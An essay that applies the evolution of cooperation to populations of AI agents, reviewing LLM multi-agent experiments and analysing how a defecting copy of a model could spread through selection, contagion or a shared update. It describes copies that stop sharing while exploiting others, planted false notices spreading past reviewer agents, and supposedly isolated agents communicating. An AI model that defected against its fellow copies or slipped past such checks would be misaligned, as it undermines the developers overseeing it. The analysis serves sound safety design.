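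Clusters of relatives might have helped by keeping thieves out. But the figures for this comparison measure energy and complexity, not stealing, and a simpler explanation also fits. On the grid, a copy lands next to its parent, where the energy supply is probably similar. With random partners, a copy can land anywhere, so programs have little chance to adapt to rich or poor areas.

Another experiment provides more direct evidence that local interaction helps cooperation. Programs had to get most of their energy by doing sums. Each could solve a sum alone or a joint sum that also used its partner's number. Rewards were multiples of the usual 24 units of energy. Each program received 5 if both solved sums alone and 6 if both solved the joint sum. If only one chose the joint sum, it received 2 and its partner 7. Programs mostly solved the joint sum, even with random partners, but they did so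 more often on the grid (a difference of 1.6 standard deviations). The joint sum takes more instructions, so the grid's programs may have solved it more often partly because they were more complex and better at arithmetic.

This experiment has inheritance, mutation and selection, so it can test whether local interaction changes what evolves, unlike an experiment in which agents only play games. But the grid both brings relatives together and makes them compete for the same places, as in Taylor's models, and the experiment did not vary these two effects separately. It also did not test the benefit-to-cost thresholds for networks.

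### Why stealing limits itself

Stealing destroys energy that the thief needs for copying itself. Two new partners have 48 units between them. If one steals δ units with each of the 11 writes needed to copy itself, the pair loses 1 + 0.2δ units per write. The energy runs out before the copy is finished if

11(1 + 0.2δ) > 48

which happens when δ is above about 17. Jha and colleagues write the general condition as 2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ), where ε is the energy each program receives, L is the number of writes, and α is the share of stolen energy that the thief keeps. In runs without mutation, stealing fell sharply when the researchers raised δ from 16 to 32, as the formula predicts. Smaller thefts don't stop the copying, but they slow it down, and in the model slower copying leaves more time for damaging mutations.

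In the simulation, the damage falls on one pair of programs while the thief is trying to reproduce. But a cheater in a flask of bacteria harms the whole culture, so the damage doesn't cancel its advantage.

Stealing energy may also harm a program's offspring, because in the model a new copy inherits whatever energy remains on the partner it replaces. If a program steals 10 units and then overwrites its partner, it has 8 more units but its copy has 10 fewer. Its lineage is 2 units worse off, so stealing benefits the lineage only if the extra energy helps the program finish copying before its partner does.

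But wasted energy doesn't fully explain why thieves stayed rare. Jha and colleagues tested four levels of efficiency, letting thieves keep from 25% to 95% of the energy they stole. Thieves made up 17% to 21% of the population at every level. If waste alone kept them rare, they should have been much more common when stealing was efficient.

To look for another cause, the researchers built a simpler model with random partners and just two types, cooperators and cheaters. They changed only the order of events:

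| Order of events | Type that takes over |
|---|---|
| The pair interacts, then the new energy levels influence who copies itself | Cheaters |
| The old energy levels influence who will copy itself, then the pair interacts | Cooperators |
| One partner copies itself onto the other, then the pair interacts | Cooperators |

In the first case, cheaters can reproduce immediately using what they take from a cooperator. In the last case, the two partners are identical by the time they interact, so cheaters can exploit only other cheaters. Copying has the same effect here as founding a group from a single cell, even though the partners met at random. Even in a well-mixed population of self-copying programs, then, interacting partners can be close relatives.

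When the order of events could also evolve, cooperators took over if mutual cheating reduced the pair's energy or left it unchanged. If mutual cheating increased the pair's energy, cooperators still made up a substantial part of the population.

Stealing spread widely in one version of the machine-code experiment, even though the programs lived on a grid. In that version, programs with more than 128 units of energy received no free energy. A theft could take a rich partner below this limit and let it collect free energy again, so stealing could increase the total supply. Living among neighbours therefore doesn't always suppress stealing. The outcome also depends on how a theft changes the energy available to both programs.

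### Language models on a fixed ring

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can act as an agent if other software gives it a written description of a situation, carries out the action it chooses and returns the result. Researchers can create a population from one model by giving each agent a different prompt (a set of instructions) or a different history.

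*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) repeated an earlier experiment, replacing the human players with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old. Each player in a ring was linked to two, four or six others. In each round, players either helped all their neighbours, at a cost of 10 points per neighbour, or did nothing. The benefit to each neighbour was two, four or six times the cost of helping them. In the earlier experiment, people sustained cooperation when this benefit-to-cost ratio was higher than the number of neighbours, the same condition as in the simple network rule.

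In groups of 25, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time under every condition. A second comparison used groups of eight, with two neighbours each and a benefit six times the cost. GPT-4 cooperated more when its partners kept changing than when they were fixed in a ring, whereas people had cooperated more in the ring. Each result is an average of only five runs. The prompt also told the models to pretend to be human, and they may behave differently without that instruction.

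In this experiment, one model at a time played repeatedly, with no inheritance or selection. The people in the original experiment did not reproduce either. They probably cooperated more on the ring because they kept the same neighbours and could respond to their past choices. Han and colleagues therefore tested whether language models adjust to lasting relationships as people do. Their negative result doesn't contradict the biological theory, which is about whose descendants spread.

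People don't always respond to networks in the same way, either. In another human experiment, cooperation settled at similar levels regardless of the network's shape. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) places language-model agents on the networks from that experiment. These agents also play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so this study too compares their behaviour with that of humans.

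### Agents that choose their neighbours

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) let AI agents change the links in their network. (MASs are multi-agent systems.) After each meeting, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and could share its opinion with others. Agents used these reputations to decide which links to make or cut.

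The researchers tested the reputation system in a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing game and an investment game. Cooperation collapsed without the system but persisted with it in all three. Cooperative agents formed lasting clusters and cut their links to agents that exploited others. Removing any one part of the system reduced cooperation.

Cooperators can therefore group together without sharing an ancestor. Relatedness, as defined in the first section, measures who receives the help, so choosing cooperative partners can raise it, just as limited dispersal does. The clusters in this experiment changed who benefited from cooperation, but the agents did not reproduce, so the experiment did not show whether cooperators would then have multiplied.

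### Imitating the neighbours

Behaviour can also spread among agents by imitation, without births and deaths. In *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, de Curtò and de Zarzà gave each of 40 agents a number between 0 and 1 for its tendency to cooperate. After every round of a prisoner's dilemma, each agent updated its number based on imitation of its neighbours (weighted 40%), its own payoff (35%) and advice from a language model (25%).

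They compared three networks. In the small-world network, agents were mostly linked to nearby agents, with a few random long-distance links. The scale-free network had a few hubs with many links, and the third network had random links. At step 30 of 50, the researchers turned six agents into pure defectors, but these agents could then change again under the usual rule.

| Network | Cooperation just before step 30 | Lowest point afterwards | Average over the last ten steps |
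|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 68% | 45% | 60% |
| Random | 68% | 43% | 55% |
| Scale-free | 69% | 35% | 46% |

Cooperation suffered most in the scale-free network, which has hubs, but each row comes from a single run. In ten runs on small-world networks, the final level of cooperation typically differed from the average by about 6 percentage points, judging by the published confidence interval. The gap between the small-world and random networks could therefore easily be due to chance. The larger gap between the small-world and scale-free networks is more suggestive of a real difference, but the comparison needs repeating.

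The update rule also makes the experiment a poor test of how cheaters spread. A defector surrounded by cooperators earns 5 points from each neighbour, the highest possible payoff. In biology, it would leave more defecting offspring. But under this rule, a high payoff pushes an agent towards cooperation even if it earned that payoff by defecting, so the defector's own payoff would pull its tendency to cooperate towards 92%. Imitation also tends to blend cooperators and defectors instead of letting one type multiply, because it makes agents more like the average of their neighbours.

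De Curtò and de Zarzà also replaced the full rule with the language model's advice alone. Over ten runs of each version, final cooperation was almost the same, at 61% with the full rule and 60% with advice alone. But cooperation fluctuated less with advice alone, soon settling at a fixed level and hardly responding when some agents became defectors.

### Telling selection from biased rewriting

Selection becomes possible when successful agents pass on their instructions or strategies. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* with a game in which agents meet at random. The donor, knowing something about the recipient's past behavior, gives away some of its resources, and the recipient gets twice that amount. After each generation, the better-scoring half survive, and new agents write their own strategies after receiving advice from the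 survivors.

Over ten generations, donations increased among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. The strategies varied, newcomers partly inherited them, and selection favoured those with higher scores. But a model might also make strategies more generous each time it rewrites them, even if generosity brings no advantage. The agents were also told that only the better half would survive, so they could have planned for it.

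*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems. Each run began with 20 agents that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but had different prompts. In each of 25 rounds, they all had to solve the same long arithmetic problem. They earned money for any answer, and those that went bankrupt were replaced. Each replacement's prompt was a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's prompt. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts was told how the market worked.

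One market fined agents for wrong answers, and the other charged them for each token (a piece of text about as long as a short word), whether or not the answer was right. In a neutral control, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied the prompts of other randomly chosen agents, regardless of performance.

| Condition | Accuracy in the first and last rounds | Tokens used in the first and last rounds |
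|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the first market and by 29 points in the control, where performance made no difference, so selection may not explain the whole rise in the first market. The control's rise was not statistically significant with ten runs and could be chance, but it could also mean that the model tends to write longer and more careful prompts. Accuracy ended significantly higher in the first market than in the control, so selection had an effect. The increase in token use did not differ significantly from the control's, so selection may not have contributed to it.

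In the second market, selection worked against the drift towards longer answers. Prompts that told agents to show no reasoning became more common, and accuracy collapsed. In eight of the ten runs, but never in the control, the whole final population descended from a single one of the original 20 agents.

The experiment shows that differences between prompts can be inherited and selected. It doesn't test cooperation, because these agents didn't help, exploit or communicate with each other, and there was no network.

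Researchers also use chance as a baseline when fixed strategies compete. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models from 2025 and 2026 to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using three styles of prompt. Agents with these strategies then competed in populations of 12, where those with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce and replace another agent. Offspring inherited their parent's strategy without mutation, and any agent could meet any other.

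If payoffs made no difference, a type that starts with a third of the population would take over in a third of runs. Aggressive strategies that started with a third took over in only 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. When they started with eight of the 12 places and a tenth of all moves were flipped at random, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, so cooperators could probably protect themselves by responding to their opponents' moves, even without a network.

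### Prompts that evolve on networks

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies agents with inherited prompts on different networks. Its 50 GPT-4o agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Their strategies are prompts in English, French or Hindi that replicate and mutate over 100 generations. This makes it a closer test of the biological theory than experiments in which agents play the game but their strategies don't replicate.

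Cooperation persisted on every network and was highest on scale-free networks. It fluctuated wildly when all the agents were linked to each other and when they formed a star around one hub. On these two networks, more cooperative agents did not tend to have higher fitness, as they did on most of the others.

The exceptions partly fit the previous section's calculations, in which neither network favours cooperation under death-birth updating and weak selection. But those calculations are for individuals that always cooperate or always cheat. An agent can follow a prompt to cooperate only with partners that cooperated before, which could explain why cooperation survived on these networks.

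The high level of cooperation on scale-free networks is the opposite of what de Curtò and de Zarzà found. They measured cooperation in a single run, after forcing some agents to defect, and used a rule that blends strategies, so the two results are hard to compare. In theory, hubs can help or harm cooperators, so either result is possible.

The results also varied with language. English-speaking populations kept a balanced mixture of strategies, French ones fluctuated most, and Hindi ones drifted towards defection. Changing the language doesn't change the game's payoffs or the links between agents, so if these differences aren't due to chance, they probably come from how GPT-4o rewrites or follows prompts in each language. A control for each language, with prompts copied regardless of payoff, could show how much of the drift comes from rewriting alone.

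## What would network topology do to a defecting variant among AI copies?

Developers often run many copies of one AI model at once, all with the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Suppose the copies on a project share useful findings, and one stops sharing but keeps using what the others find. Something about it must have changed, such as its weights, instructions or memory. That copy is now a defecting variant, like a bacterium that stops making siderophores but still takes them up.

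A mutant bacterium spreads by leaving descendants. A defecting variant could spread by three routes, and each needs a different theory.

| Route | How defection spreads | Does the variant need a high score? | Theory that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | A developer or an automated system duplicates successful copies | Yes | Kin selection and evolution on networks |
| Contagion | Other copies pick up the behaviour from messages or shared memory | No | Epidemiology, and models of opinions and conventions |
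| Central update | The developer sends one changed version to every copy | No | Common-cause failure |

The biology in the earlier sections applies directly only to selection. For contagion, *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) recommends network epidemiology, the study of how infections pass along contacts. Defection caused by a central update doesn't pass from copy to copy. Engineers call this common-cause failure, because many parts fail for the same reason.

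### Launching a team from one copy

Experiments have shown that prompts can evolve by selection, but none described earlier followed a defecting variant through teams of working copies. Predictions about how selection would affect such a variant are therefore inferences from microbes and mathematical models.

Launching a team of ten from a single AI copy resembles founding a group from a single cell. If all the members have the founder's weights, instructions and memory, a defecting founder produces a team of defectors with nobody to exploit. A developer can also check the founder first. Suppose 5% of the available copies are defectors and the check catches 80% of them. About 1% of the copies that pass are then defectors, so about 1% of teams launched from one checked copy would consist of defectors. If the developer instead built each team from ten different checked copies, about 10% of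 teams would contain a defector, nearly always with nine helpers to exploit.

As with bacteria, this protection doesn't stop new variants from arising after launch. It also depends on keeping teams apart. The bread mould described earlier lost the benefit of starting from single spores when its colonies fused, and teams that read each other's memory might lose their protection in a similar way.

### A team of ten under two ranking rules

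Competition among copies is local if a developer chooses which ones to duplicate by ranking them within each team, and global if the developer ranks whole teams by their output.

Suppose each copy in a team of ten does work worth 10 points. A helper gives up 2 points to add 1 point to each teammate's score. In a team with one defector, the nine helpers score 16 each and the defector scores 19.

Under the first rule, the system keeps and duplicates the five highest-scoring copies in the team, breaking ties at random.

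| Round | Defectors | Score of each helper | Score of each defector | Team output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 16 | 19 | 163 |
| 1 | 2 | 15 | 18 | 156 |
| 2 | 4 | 13 | 16 | 142 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 114 |
| 4 | 10 | none left | 10 | 100 |

The defectors take over in four rounds, although the team's output falls by more than a third. Making help more valuable would not prevent this. If each helper added 5 points to every colleague's work instead of 1, the defector's lead would grow from 3 points to 7, because each helper receives help from one fewer colleague than a defector does.

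Under the second rule, the system compares ten teams, keeps the five with the highest output and duplicates them whole. Suppose nine teams contain only helpers and produce 170 points each. The team with the defector produces 163, so the system drops it. The defector scores 19, the highest of all 100 copies, compared with 17 for a helper in an all-helper team, but it leaves no descendants.

This works only if the teams differ. If every team has one defector, they all produce 163 points, and ranking them achieves nothing. Starting each new team from one randomly chosen copy would restore the differences, since on average nine in ten new teams would contain only helpers. But starting each new team from the old team's highest scorer would select a defector every time, and every new team would produce only 100 points.

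Noise also makes defectors harder to remove. One defector lowers its team's output by about 4%, which a developer could easily miss if some teams have harder tasks than others. Its own score is 19% higher than its teammates', so individual scores give a much stronger signal to promote the defector than team output gives to remove it.

### How an error travels through a team

Contagion doesn't depend on these rankings. A copy with a low score can still influence the others if they read its messages. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how a false claim spreads among agents that reuse each other's output. An error that starts small grows if

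βρ > δ

where β (beta) is the chance that an agent adopts the error in one round because of one neighbour that holds it, and δ (delta) is the chance that an agent drops it again. ρ (rho) is a property of the network called its spectral radius. If everyone has k neighbours, ρ is k, and in a star of n agents it is √(n − 1).

For ten agents with links that work in both directions, the spectral radius ρ is 2 on a ring, 3 on a star and 9 if everyone is linked. If agents drop errors 30% of the time, an error grows on the ring when the chance of passing it along a link is above 15%. The threshold is 10% on the star and 3.3% when everyone is linked.

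Xie and colleagues tested agent teams built with six widely used software frameworks by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. In stars, it spread to all the workers once the central agent had adopted it. When agents broadcast to everyone, it reached the whole group within three steps. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up with the error, including in some teams that had an agent assigned to review the work.

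In the fitted model, a single link passed on the error 37% of the time when every agent could talk to every other, compared with 92% in a chain. But an agent that heard the error from three others had a 75% chance of adopting it. Agents almost never dropped the error, with δ at 2.5% or less in every case. At these rates, an error would grow on any network with two-way links, so topology mainly affects how fast it spreads and how much its starting point matters. Getting agents to correct errors might help more than removing a few links.

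The starting point mattered most in stars. In the two star-shaped frameworks, an error planted in the central agent reached 100% of agents. An error planted in an outer agent reached 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because it could spread only if the central agent adopted it first. Based on these results, an error equally likely to start at any position in a star of ten would reach about 19% to 24% of agents on average, so a star can contain most random errors despite its very vulnerable centre.

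Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, compared networks of six agents that answered factual questions while some agents or messages were corrupted. The average cascade size was 2.1 on a ring, 4.8 when every agent was linked to every other, and 5.6 on a network with hubs. Accuracy varied much less, from 84% on the ring to 80% with hubs. Six agents are too few to show much about large networks with hubs, but the results agree with Xie and colleagues' finding that errors spread further in denser or more centralised networks.

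Cutting links also has a drawback, because communication can spread corrections as well as mistakes. In Jamshidi's overall comparison, agents that talked to each other made unsupported claims 11.8% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent, at 13.1%. Comparing networks fairly is difficult because agents with more links exchange more messages. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility* therefore argues for fixing how much agents communicate before comparing topologies.

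### One agent that refuses to change its mind

A defecting variant might keep repeating its position no matter how often the others disagree. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) used a model from the social sciences to calculate how much one such agent can influence a group. In each round, an ordinary agent's opinion moves partly towards its own initial view and partly towards its neighbours' opinions, while the stubborn agent's opinion stays fixed. They found that the model closely matched the behaviour of real language-model agents.

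The table applies their formulas to agents that weight all their neighbours equally and whose final opinion depends half on their own initial view and half on their neighbours' opinions. It shows how much of the group's average final opinion comes from the stubborn agent.

| Number of agents | At the centre of a star | Everyone linked | At the edge of a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 19% | 14% |
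| 100 | 50.5% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

Adding ordinary agents dilutes a stubborn agent's influence unless the stubborn agent is at the centre of a star network. There it still determines about half of the result in a group of 100, because the outer agents hear only from it.

If ordinary agents have no lasting attachment to their initial views, however, a single agent that never yields eventually persuades everyone connected to it, and topology only changes how long this takes. Ordinary agents that held more firmly to their views would resist better, but they would also find it harder to agree, even on a correct answer.

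### How many agents it takes to change a convention

An opinion can shift gradually, but whether copies share their findings may depend more on what other copies usually do. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) measured how large a minority has to be to overturn an established convention.

The agents played a naming game. Two linked agents each picked one of two words, such as "tall" or "short", and scored if they picked the same one. Each agent remembered its last five interactions. Agents had no incentive to make the whole population agree, but the population settled on one word for nearly all combinations of model and word pair.

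The researchers simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Running a live language model for every choice would have been too expensive, so they used the probabilities with which four older models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) chose each word given each possible memory. Earlier tests had found that this method closely reproduced the behaviour of groups of live models.

To measure the critical mass, the team started with 10,000 agents that had all settled on one word and replaced some of them with agents that always used the other word. The critical mass is the smallest share of these committed agents that converts the population in at least half of the runs.

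| Position of the committed agents | Median critical mass, network with large hubs | Median critical mass, more even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

On the network with large hubs, about half the agents had four or five links, while the best-connected had up to 100. Hubs take part in many more interactions, so converting the population took about 260 committed agents when they occupied the hubs, but about 3,500 when they occupied the least-connected positions.

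The results behind these medians varied widely between models and words. At the hubs, the mean was 9.0%, more than three times the median, because some conventions were much harder to overturn. In seven cases with committed agents in the least-connected positions, the convention changed only when every agent was committed. But Llama's agents abandoned some words when only one to 32 agents in 10,000 were committed to the alternative.

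Passaro and colleagues also compared networks with committed agents placed at random. The next table gives the median critical mass when each agent has four neighbours and when any agent can meet any other. The preferred word is the one that the model's agents tend to settle on in a well-mixed population.

| Model | Replacing preferred word, four neighbours | Replacing preferred word, well-mixed | Replacing other word, four neighbours | Replacing other word, well-mixed |
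|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 16.6% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | 12.8% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 42.2% | 43.5% | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.7% | 23.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For most models, tipping a network took a smaller minority than tipping a well-mixed population. But the four topologies followed the expected order, from the sparsest network (easiest to tip) to the well-mixed population (hardest), in only five of the eight combinations of model and direction. With Llama, the order reversed when the committed agents opposed the preferred word.

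Sparse networks are often easier to tip, probably because committed agents cluster by chance. If 13% of agents are committed and everyone has four neighbours, about 8% of agents have at least two committed neighbours. The new word is already at least as common as the old one among those agents' neighbours, and once those agents switch, they can influence others. In a well-mixed population, everyone meets committed agents about 13% of the time, so no such clusters form.

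The naming game differs from cheating because both agents benefit from choosing the same word, and neither gives up anything to help the other. If copies stop helping when many of their neighbors have stopped, a large enough group of defectors might similarly lead the rest of a population to defect. The critical mass could be smaller than in the naming game because defecting saves effort, or larger because training has made the models cooperative.

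A lone variant among 10,000 copies would be far below most of these thresholds. It would first have to multiply by another route, for instance through a system that duplicates high-scoring copies. The routes can therefore reinforce each other, because selection can produce a minority large enough for the variant to spread by contagion.

### Hubs that nobody planned

Agents that choose their own contacts can create hubs even if a developer tries to avoid them. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, studied networks of 100 agents that answered questions or debated together. When one agent messaged another, the recipient decided how much to communicate with the sender in future. Types of agent that were already prominent attracted even more communication.

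The hubs arose partly from the researchers' protocol, which offered prominent types of agent as contacts more often because an agent in a large network can't consider everyone. The agents themselves decided how much weight to give each contact. In some cases, the instructions that defined the agents' roles made weaker models more central than stronger ones.

False claims from central agents spread to a larger share of the network, and true evidence from them did more to improve the group's accuracy. Making prominent agents even more prominent helped when they were more capable and hurt when they were not. Copies of one model don't differ in basic ability, but they can have different roles and memories, so a defecting variant could still end up at a hub.

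Hubs may also be easier to influence. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked a small language model to decide whether to share political posts, telling it how many of its contacts had already done so. With 20 contacts, it became more likely than not to share when about 30% of them (6) had shared. With 152 contacts, about 10% (roughly 15) was enough. A well-connected agent can therefore switch while a large majority of its contacts have not, although the number that have switched is larger.

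In simulations with 1,000 agents, posts generally spread more easily on networks with hubs. But a post about gun rights needed the smallest push on a sparse network without large hubs, because one contact sharing it was often enough to persuade an agent. Topology alone did not predict what would spread, so forecasting how defection passes between AI copies would also require measuring how a copy responds to different numbers of defecting contacts.

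Copies can also communicate through links that nobody designed. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated shared a message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A plan of the intended network therefore can't show on its own how far a defecting variant could reach.

### One update for every copy

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies, and each has an independent 1% chance of becoming a defector. On average, ten copies will defect, and it is practically impossible for all 1,000 to defect. If the developer instead sends every copy the same update, which has a 1% chance of making them all defect, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of no defectors and a 1% chance of 1,000.

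The pattern of links between the copies does not affect these odds, since even completely isolated copies would receive the flawed update. Comparing copies would not reveal the problem, because they would all behave the same way, including any assigned to check the others' work.

Staggering the update helps here. If the developer first sends it to ten copies and watches them, only 1% of the population is exposed. This resembles checking a founder before launching a team. It works only if the flaw appears during the trial, and it might not if copies defect only in rare situations.

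Copies could also start defecting together without an update. Since they have the same weights, they may all respond alike to the same unusual instruction or event. A defecting microbe differs from its neighbours at some gene, but here there would be no variant, only a previously hidden tendency that all the copies share. Cooperation would collapse even though relatedness was at its maximum.

### Where the comparison with microbes breaks down

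Bacteria stay near their relatives because they can't easily go anywhere else, but copies of a model can start on any available machine. If the system puts each new copy in a random position, a helper's descendants are no more likely than anyone else's to receive its help. A sparse communication network then gives helpers no protection against selection, because a descendant of any copy can replace any other copy, wherever the two are in the network.

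The developer can also keep relatives together deliberately. Duplicating a successful team and moving it elsewhere resembles budding dispersal, but without the risk of death that organisms face when they travel. Developers therefore choose the amount of mixing, which biologists have to measure.

Links between agents can change just as easily. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes systems that change which agents take part for each question, remove redundant links to save money, or design a new network for each task. Changing links can help cooperators, because agents can cut off a defector as soon as they recognise it, as in the reputation experiment described earlier. But frequent changes also break up clusters of cooperators before they can benefit from being neighbours.

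Passaro and colleagues tested how reshuffling affects conventions by redrawing every link before each interaction while keeping the number of links per agent the same. The population typically reached agreement 14% faster. With one pair of words, however, Llama's agents on networks with few large hubs had reached agreement only because they kept the same neighbours, and they stopped reaching it once the links were reshuffled. When everyone has the same number of links, constant reshuffling makes a network behave like a well-mixed population, so its links at any one moment are little help in predicting how behaviour will spread.

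Copies also differ from microbes in that a developer can restore them to their original weights and instructions, while a bacterium has no backup of a lost gene. Restoring a copy may not be enough if it then reads a shared memory that still contains the variant's messages. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that shared memory makes such a reversal much harder than in a single-agent system.

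Correcting errors early also limits contamination. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, agents had produced the equivalent of one round of contaminated work when a correction came at the second step, but almost four rounds when it came at the sixth. Later work builds on earlier mistakes, so removing the agent that made them doesn't undo the damage.

### When protection against one route opens another

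Some networks that help cooperators under selection are dangerous when behaviour spreads by contagion. In the earlier table of stars, the best arrangement for cooperators was many stars with linked hubs, but a stubborn or mistaken agent at a hub would reach unusually many others. A developer who used this arrangement to favour helpful copies would have to guard the hubs much more closely than the other positions.

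In a sparse network, having few neighbours makes cooperation easier under death-birth updating and slows the spread of errors. But for most of the models Passaro and colleagues tested, it also allowed a smaller committed minority to overturn a convention. Whether sparse links protect the copies therefore depends on whether defection spreads like an error, which can start from one agent, or like a convention, which usually needs a critical mass.

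The table applies the earlier results to some possible arrangements. Its entries for selection and central updates are inferences, while those for contagion are based partly on the experiments with agents.

| Arrangement | Selection | Contagion | Central update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | Gives helpers no protection | Errors spread fastest, but for most models tested a convention needs a larger minority to tip it | No protection |
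| Few links per copy | Helps if new copies stay near their parents | Slows errors, but often makes conventions easier to tip | No protection |
| Many stars with linked hubs | Can strongly favour helpers | Very vulnerable at the hubs | No protection |
| Isolated teams, ranked by output | Favours helpers if the teams differ | Keeps defection within one team | No protection, unless teams receive updates at different times |
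| Frequent resets to one checked version | Removes variants before they multiply | Clears the copies, but not necessarily their shared memory | A flaw in that version reaches everyone |
| Several different models | Gives selection more differences to act on | May slow the spread if the models respond differently | Limits a flaw to the copies of one model |

Frequent resets keep the copies alike, so selection has little variation to act on, but the whole system then depends on one version. Using several models instead limits the damage from a single flawed update, but the models will probably differ in how much they help each other. If the system also ranks copies within teams, it will tend to duplicate whichever model helps the others least.
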